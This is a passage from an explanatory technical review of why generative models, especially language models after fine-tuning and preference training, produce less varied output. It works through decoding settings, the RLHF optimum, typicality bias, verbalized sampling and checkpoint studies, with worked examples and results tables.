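Less training data clearly goes with less variety, but the entropy bias is probably only a small part of the reason. If the 100,000 photographs in the smallest ImageNet subset were a random selection, a program that returned them at random would show about 18,000 different ones in 20,000 draws, and its Vendi score would be close to the 2,534 scored by real photographs. StyleGAN-XL scored a tenth of that, so it failed to reproduce most of the variety in its training set. Even the best ImageNet model's 10% shortfall is hard to attribute to limited data, because its training set had more than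 a million images.

The proposed correction is to raise the model's entropy. Farnia and colleagues show that if the real distribution has at least a certain entropy, moving the model to the nearest distribution with that much entropy can't take it further from the real one. In training, this means subtracting a multiple of the entropy from the loss. For a diffusion model that is already trained, the sampler can instead steer each new image away from earlier ones. A third method gives unusual images more weight in an existing set, but it can't add anything the set lacks.

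In one test on ImageNet, nudging raised a diffusion model's Vendi score from 604 to 751, closing only about 13% of the gap to real images, which scored 1,748. It also brought the generated images closer to the real ones on a standard measure of overall similarity.

### What decoding settings remove

Decoding is the step that turns a language model's probabilities into text. Most decoding methods are designed to reduce the variety of the model's output. A temperature below 1 reduces variety without excluding any token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step.

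Suppose that a text begins "Behind the house stood an old" and that the model allows only six next words. The program applies a temperature of 0.7 and then top-p with p = 0.9:

| Next word | Model's probability | After temperature 0.7 | After top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 40% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| pine | 22% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| maple | 14% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| willow | 10% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| elm | 8% | 5.1% | 0 |
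| yew | 6% | 3.4% | 0 |
| Entropy | 2.27 bits | 1.99 bits | 1.62 bits |
| Effective number of words | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The temperature step raises each probability to the power 1/0.7, which gives 0.270 for "oak". The six results add up to 0.528, so the new probability of "oak" is 0.270/0.528, or 51.2%. Top-p then adds up the new probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total reaches the cutoff. The first three words reach 84.4%, and "willow" takes the total past the cutoff to 91.5%, so "elm" and "yew" are dropped. Without the temperature step, top-p would have kept "elm", because the first four words had a total of only 86%. The two settings reinforce each other, and "elm" and "yew", which originally had a combined probability of 14%, never appear.

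Ordinary settings like these are too weak to explain Parikh's census, where "oak" made up 95% of the trees. Raising "oak" from 40% to 95% in this example would take a temperature of about 0.2, but the requested temperature in the census was 1. Some services ignored that setting, but most of the concentration was probably already in the models' probabilities.

Developers restrict sampling because models would otherwise produce nonsensical tokens fairly often. Tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at a given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. If 1% of draws are bad, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad token. Likelihood training contributes to this because it penalises missing a real continuation far more than putting a little probability on a bad one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of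 Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining ones are possible in real text. Such a threshold may also remove rare but good words, like "yew" in the example.

### Why the most probable text is dull

Some decoding methods go further and look for the most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts, extends each with possible next tokens, and again keeps the most probable results. It can find texts that greedy decoding misses because they begin with a less likely word.

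Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed how badly this works for open-ended writing. They had a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then measured each set's perplexity, how many passages ended in a loop, and its Self-BLEU, a measure of how many phrases the passages share:

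| Source of text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% | 0.44 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% | 0.44 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.39 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.32 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.28 |

Unrestricted sampling produced text more erratic than human writing. Top-p 0.95 brought it close to the human level on all three measures, so mild truncation corrected an excess of variety in this model. Top-k 40 reduced variety below the human level, and adding a lower temperature made the text far too predictable, and so easier to detect with tools that flag low perplexity.

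Human text had a much lower probability per token than the text beam search found, so a search that found even more probable text would have moved further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues proposed that people avoid stating the obvious, and that human text is therefore never as predictable as it could be. Model output that loops is the extreme case of predictable text. Each time a phrase occurs, the model gives a higher probability to its next occurrence, so a method that always follows the highest probability keeps repeating the phrase.

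In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) connect both observations to information. A very probable text carries little information by definition, and a phrase carries less each time it is repeated. They propose that natural text keeps the information in each word close to the amount a reader would expect, which is the entropy of the next-word distribution. Their sampling method ranks tokens by how close their information is to this entropy and keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. In the tree example the entropy is 2.27 bits. "Pine" carries 2.18 bits, "maple" 2.84 and "oak" only 1.32, so with a total of 30% the method would keep "pine" and "maple" and discard "oak", the most likely word.

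The evidence for locally typical sampling is weaker than the evidence for the explanation behind it. People rated stories written by humans and by a GPT-2 model of the same size, fine-tuned for story writing. Locally typical sampling scored 4.13 or 4.15 depending on its setting, other sampling methods scored between 4.09 and 4.13, and human stories scored 4.12, with a standard error of 0.02. Ratings differed little between good sampling methods, or between those methods and human writers.

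The problem with greedy decoding persisted after GPT-2. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1, a much more capable model. Readers judged continuations from the 8-billion-parameter version to be at least as good as the original human text 26% of the time with greedy decoding, and 39% when sampling with top-p, top-k and a lower temperature. The passages were 256 tokens long, including the opening. Greedy decoding also repeated words more, with only 35% of the last 96 tokens distinct, compared with 57% for the sampled text and 74% for the originals. Even the 70-billion-parameter version produced only 51% distinct tokens with greedy decoding.

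Carlsson and colleagues then trained the smaller model repeatedly on just 2,000 passages, until it predicted them almost perfectly. On other texts, the entropy of its next-token predictions fell by more than half. Even so, with greedy decoding the share of distinct tokens rose to 63%, and readers judged its text at least as good as the original 43% of the time. A model can thus give nearly all the probability to one token at each step and still write a varied passage, but with greedy decoding it will write the same passage every time it gets the same prompt.

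## How preference training narrows a model's output

Likelihood training pushes a base model to cover the range of its data. Preference training instead rewards answers that people rate highly, even if they are less varied than human writing.

The pseudonymous researcher Janus described the resulting repetition in a 2022 essay, *Mysteries of Mode Collapse*. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues measured it and found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs but made their output less varied. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* lists odd side effects, such as tuned models that drift into rhyme when a user wants unrhymed poetry. It also suggests that companies tolerate the problem because preference training improves each answer, which every user sees, while the loss of variety shows only across many answers.

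Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B each answer a set of real chatbot requests ten times. On average, the base model's ten answers to a request had 8.1 distinct meanings, and the post-trained model's had 2.6. But the base model scored only 1.3 for quality, as rated by a separate model, while the post-trained model scored 7.6, so a good part of the lost variety probably consisted of bad answers.

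### The distribution that training aims for

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. The penalty is the reverse divergence from the previous section, here with natural logarithms, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, always giving the same top-scoring answer would be optimal, even if other answers scored equally well.

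To find the best π, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes π_ref cancel, as a short proof in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and its divergence is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. The ideal tuned model's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

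The exponential makes this target very sensitive to small differences in reward. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the odds of raters preferring answer A to answer B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. The odds in the target are then 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues named this effect "preference collapse" in 2024.

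### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the ratings themselves add a further push toward the ordinary. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They model it by splitting the reward into true quality and familiarity, with the log-probability under the base model as the measure of familiarity:

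r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

A positive α means that raters reward familiarity for its own sake. (The original formula has a noise term too, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels.) In the formula for the target, the new term becomes exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature below 1, in this case 1/(1 + α/β). But training has built this effect into the model, so the user can't simply switch it off.

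A reference model might give three equally good one-token answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 in one set of ratings. Developers choose β, and it varies a lot between training runs, so the value of 0.1 used here is illustrative. With these values, the exponent is 6.7. Raising the probabilities to that power gives 0.00962, 0.00031 and 0.00002, which rescale to 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%.

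| | Exponent | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 1.57 | 59.3% | 26.6% | 14.1% | 2.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| β = 0.01 | 58 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.0 |

So a modest bias can produce concentration like that in Parikh's census of one-word answers. In the previous section's tree example, lowering the temperature to about 0.2 raised "oak" from 40% to 95%. With α = 0.57, a β of 0.14 has the same effect.

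The formula overstates the effect of typicality bias on longer answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, which equals the average only when the answer is one token long. If raters respond to the average, then the exponent among answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). With β = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the exponent is 1.06, which barely changes the model's output. On this estimate, typicality bias explains repetitive one-word answers much better than repetitive stories.

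### Estimating the bias from ratings

The estimate comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They calculated how probable each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the difference in average log-probability to predict which answer in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The coefficient on that difference, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference multiplied the odds that raters found an answer more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

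Chance can't explain these coefficients, but it is less clear that they measure a preference for familiar text. Of two equally correct answers, one that is rambling, badly organised or full of grammatical mistakes is improbable under a base model and also deserves a lower rating. HelpSteer's ratings for coherence and verbosity could have helped to separate these explanations, but the regression has only one predictor. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so some of α is probably a reasonable preference for well-formed text. A cleaner test would show raters pairs of answers that differ only in how conventional they are.

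Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This test doesn't adjust for correctness. GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets, so the result doesn't reflect only human preferences. Language models used as judges also tend to favour text they can easily predict.

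If the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, because the reward is supposed to reproduce what raters prefer.

### A narrow target without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual training objective specifies a narrow distribution even when the rewards are free of any such bias. They compare two answers under the optimum, where Z cancels:

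ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, only the difference in reward counts. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the answer with the higher reward about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, so a model that reached this optimum would in practice give only that answer.

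Equal rewards are common in training on checkable tasks, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For any two correct answers, the reward term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 9% of the time and by an unusual one 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. With a very small β, the optimally tuned model uses the standard method 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But "collapse" is a strong word for it, since the tuned model is no narrower among correct answers than the reference model was and uses the unusual method ten times as often.

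Switching the penalty from a reverse to a forward divergence doesn't necessarily help. The optimum has a different formula, but it can still have a single peak, and it still leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than the direction. As in distillation, reverse divergence drops peaks mainly when the model is too simple to match its target.

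*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to conclude the opposite, that the penalty *prevents* mode collapse. The proof uses the same optimum and observes that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is true, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also above zero, and no user will ever see an answer that unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better explanation: maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only resists it.

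### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations use the same formula and could both be right, but they make different predictions for answers of the same true quality. With typicality bias, the gap between a common answer and a rarer one widens, and more so as β falls. Without the bias, the gap stays the same if the rewards are exactly equal. If the rewards contain small random errors instead, one answer will still dominate, but it may be an unusual one.

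Plotting the log-probabilities of equally good answers after training against their values before training would test for typicality bias. The slope should be 1 + α/β if the bias is present and 1 if the rewards are unbiased, with scatter around the line in the unbiased case if the rewards are noisy. A more direct experiment would subtract the estimated bias, α ln π_ref(y), from the reward and retrain the model with the same β. Recovering most of the lost variety would show that biased ratings were the main cause. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the reward model to future work.

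In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A program gave a reward of 1 to outputs in the valid format and 0 to the rest, so raters' taste played no part in the reward. All valid outputs earned the same reward, so the ideal optimum would have kept their relative probabilities. The researchers then trained the model with online DPO, which keeps generating new training pairs from the current model, and sampled 10,000 outputs. The number of distinct values for an attribute, as a share of valid outputs, fell from 24% to 8.5%, averaged over the three attributes.

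That comparison overstates the loss, because only 46% of the original model's outputs were valid, and a smaller sample has a higher share of distinct values. The original model produced about 1,100 distinct values per attribute in 4,600 valid outputs, and the trained model produced about 850 in 10,000. Variety still fell, since a larger sample from an unchanged distribution would have contained more distinct values. Offline DPO, which takes all its pairs from the original model, produced about 2,000 distinct values per attribute and showed no clear loss.

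Online DPO therefore narrowed the output without biased raters or a narrower target, which leaves the training procedure as the likely cause. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. The ideal distribution removes every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, but a real network often can't represent it. When β is small, the closest distributions the network can reach concentrate on a few safe answers. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't include the size of the effect.

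Tuned models can favour particular names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of its invented people Astrid. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that begin "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a man called Liam. Astrid and Elara are not among the most common names in English text. Typicality bias sharpens what the base model already favours, so it can explain these names only if base models also favour them in the same context.

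### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. Even if a collapsed model gives much the same reply every time, a reply with five jokes contains some variety. A program can then pick one joke according to the stated probabilities. Asking only for answers with a probability below, say, 10% pushes the model toward less common ones.

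The accompanying proof shows that a list with probabilities can reproduce the reference distribution if the model's probabilities are right. Whether they are right has to be tested, and one test was encouraging. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large public training dataset, with a divergence of 0.12.

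On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised an embedding-based measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. In a post-trained 70-billion-parameter model it retained 67% of the base model's diversity in poems, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts. Human raters also judged how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

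| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounted for 93% of the improvement, so asking for probabilities added very little. For stories, nearly all of the improvement came when the prompt asked for probabilities. That prompt also tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution, so the difference could be due to either the probabilities or the other wording.

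*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many correct answers, the original verbalized sampling prompt had no advantage over one that just asks for all the answers. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers, the simpler prompt covered 93% of the correct ones and verbalized sampling covered 78%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. With up to 1,000 answers, the gap shrank to about two percentage points for both models.

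More varied output can be useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 maths questions with each prompting method and trained small models on them. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks. Training on questions generated one at a time, which were repetitive, lowered the average to 30.6%. Training on questions generated as plain lists raised it to 34.3%, and training on questions from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

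The method takes more time and tokens per request, and quality falls when the list is too long. The basic version also reduced quality somewhat, especially in small models, but versions that add step-by-step reasoning or several turns avoided this in larger ones. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues avoid the quality problem by combining the tuned model with its base model, which is possible only when the developer has published the base model. A simple rule determines which model writes each word. For example, the base model writes where its own top choice has a low probability, since many continuations are plausible there, while the tuned model writes punctuation or function words such as "and". The best rule improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needs no training.

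### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Verbalized sampling relies on models being able to describe variety that they don't produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this gap by giving GPT-4o a distribution and asking it to draw one value, repeating the request 200 times at temperature 1. When the target was a uniform choice from 1 to 5, 94.3% of the calls returned the same number. When it was 70% A and 30% B, every call returned A. Reversing the percentages changed every answer to B, so the model did use them, but only to pick the more likely option.

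Requests for a random number with no other instructions had similar results. The model picked 42 in 78% of calls when the range was 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when it was 1 to 10. When instructed not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

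Jang and colleagues then asked for the whole distribution in a single reply. On average, the model put only 3% of the probability in the wrong place, compared with at least 43% for eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt already contained the distribution and the model only had to repeat it.

The survey test is better evidence that tuned models retain some knowledge of variety. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and had GPT-4o answer as 100 different people, which is how some researchers simulate polls. The combined answers put 46% of the probability in the wrong place. The error fell to 22% when the model instead estimated the distribution of public opinion in one reply. Part of the problem was that the simulated people hardly varied their answers. In a smaller set of repeated trials,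 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times.

Typicality bias in preference data can't fully explain this failure, since Jang and colleagues also found it in a model whose developer mentions no post-training other than supervised fine-tuning. Their results fit the wider claim that post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs, but don't show why this happens.

### Training for variety

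Developers can also change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the condition under which two answers are equally probable at the optimum:

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)]

In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer answer had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The condition puts the threshold at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The model should favor the familiar answer above this value and the rarer, higher-reward answer below it. The simulated model switched from the familiar answer to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

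To make all good answers equally probable, the researchers adjust the rewards until the condition holds for every pair. They pick one good answer z that the reference model gives often, and replace the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. The three answers in the earlier example would each get a third. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the change amounts to setting α to −β, so the exponent 1 + α/β is zero. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

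Lanchantin and colleagues instead change which answers are paired for training. Ordinary DPO typically contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), samples a pool of answers, scores them with a reward model, and forms one group from those near the top of the score range and another from those near the bottom. It then trains the model to favor the most unusual answer in the top group over the most common answer in the bottom group. An answer can count as unusual because it has a low probability under the model, because it contains words rare in the pool, or because another language model picked it as the most different.

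Online DPO had reduced the share of different values in the task of inventing people to 8.5%, while online DivPO raised it to 54%. Nearly all outputs of both models were valid, and their quality scores were similar. In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. When the top and bottom groups each covered 30% of the score range, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower.

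Diversity increased much less in full stories. The researchers gave the lists to the original Llama model and had it write a paragraph from each. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained 814 different words per title, compared with 708 for DPO's lists and 766 for the original model's own. Counting words may also overstate the method's benefit, since a model can raise the count by choosing "perspicacious" over "watchful" without changing the idea. The quality scores came from an automated reward model, which may itself have learned to score familiar text higher.

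The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three other training methods with the same goal. One trains on many valid answers to each prompt, one gives unusual answers more weight in the objective, and one rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

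## Where in the training process the narrowing appears

Preference training can narrow a model's output, but researchers disagree about whether it causes most of the narrowing. The oldest explanation is that it does. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites two studies in support of this. Robert Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, and Liu's "Alignment Tax" study found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it. A second explanation is that most of the loss happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. A third is that the base model already favours a few answers and later training only makes this visible.

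The stage at which the narrowing appears affects what developers should change. Better ratings would help if preference training is the cause, and more varied example answers would help if fine-tuning is. If the base model is already narrow, the remedy may have to start with pretraining.

To find where the narrowing appears, researchers need a copy of the model from each stage of training, called a checkpoint. Most companies publish only the finished model, so researchers rely on two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trains Olmo from scratch and builds Tülu on Meta's Llama base models.

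### Three training lines from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with seven billion parameters. They used prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two answers.

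The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. It is fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly and is fine-tuned on data from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks. The RL-Zero line skips fine-tuning and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model.

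The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or added, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's fine-tuning increased variety, even though its figure is −38% relative to the base model. It started from the already fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and training on the broader data raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore add variety as well as remove it, as Skobelev and colleagues also found when they trained models on human answers.

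DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in Instruct but only 4% in Think, which had little variety left by that stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are all alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair are alike too, so the model learns little from the pair. The variety lost at any stage thus depends on the stages before it, and Think's 4% doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

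RL-Zero preserved most of the base model's variety, but also most of its weaknesses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, and preferred Think's and Instruct's about 97% of the time. RL-Zero training barely changed the model, so the variety that remained is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety in general.

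Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to training data, particularly Think's two teachers. This is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting points and in whether they write out reasoning. Nobody has retrained Think with ten teachers and everything else unchanged.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Some of the variety lost in tuning was of no use to users. Suppose a base model attempts a maths problem 16 times. It gets eight attempts right, using two different methods between them, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. A tuned model that solves the problem all 16 times, using the same two methods, gives much less varied answers but has lost only the mistakes.

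To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks whose answers a program can check and measured the average distance among all answers and among the correct ones alone. A fall that also appears among the correct answers is real narrowing. The next table shows the results for the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems.

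| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Fall among correct answers as a share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
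| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column is based on the study's detailed results. The study's summary gives similar or somewhat lower shares for most tasks, but only 38% for MBPP, which looks like the share due to removed mistakes instead.

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval came from removing wrong programs, while nearly all of the loss on IFEval was narrowing among acceptable answers. The comparison probably understates the narrowing on hard tasks, because it includes only problems with at least two correct answers. The base model solved under a fifth of HumanEval, presumably the easier problems, where correct programs tend to look alike.

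Narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. This common way to improve accuracy involves sampling many answers and choosing the most frequent one. Voting works better if the attempts differ. On the algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a version of Think without written reasoning both had an accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think version.

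Stories have no wrong answers to remove, yet the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in both Think and Instruct. A measure of how many different words and phrases the stories contained rose from 0.23 to about 0.80. The tuned models told more similar stories in more varied language, so the narrowing would not have shown up in a measure of wording alone.

### Switching off visible reasoning

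Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike only because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion every time. They inserted an empty block of reasoning at the start of each reply, which made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on the tasks with checkable answers. Variety hardly changed on most tasks (on GSM8K, the average distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without), and on some it fell.

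They attribute this to fine-tuning, which has already changed which answers the model is likely to give. Writing out its reasoning helps the model carry out a solution without mistakes, but the preference for that solution is in the weights and remains when the reasoning is removed. The Instruct line supports this explanation, since it never writes out its reasoning and became just as narrow.

Detailed results from Karouzos and colleagues show that Think's summaries regained variety when it wrote them without reasoning, although the paper states that variety recovered on none of the tasks. The distance between its summaries of online posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For one set of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 in the base model. The summaries also became much worse, which probably explains part of the increase. Variety did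 not recover on most of the other tasks, though it rose slightly for stories and formatting instructions.

Parikh's census, by contrast, found that switching off reasoning made models' answers less conventional. The results are compatible because the census measured how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers from the same model differ from one another. Removing the reasoning could shift a model from one frequent answer to another without making it less repetitive.

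### Adding metaphors to the training data

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the narrowing starts in the base model. They first gave 100 open-ended requests to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, in two sizes each, and sampled 50 answers per request at each training stage. The average similarity between a model's answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.81 to 0.84 after the final stage.

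This evidence is weaker than it appears. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, so Tülu's 0.71 after fine-tuning may reflect little repetition. DPO then raised the smaller Tülu model's similarity substantially, to 0.80. Fortier and colleagues also left base models out of this comparison, so it can't show how much of the similarity fine-tuning added.

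Their next experiment directly tested the effect of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 involved the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the model might use for them. The tuned model still had favourite images, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. On average, the favourite image appeared in 39% of the metaphors for a topic.

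In further runs, the researchers added one metaphor for each test topic. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's average share of the output rose to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of the output. One run used deliberately odd metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. The model didn't pick up any of them, even though the training went through each example about 14 times.

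Fine-tuning can introduce an unlikely image, but it needs more repetition than a likely one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can only amplify convergence, not introduce it. In their own follow-up, however, the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples. Commercial datasets with millions of examples, many of them written by the same few models, could easily repeat an idea that often.

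### Making base models converge by prompting

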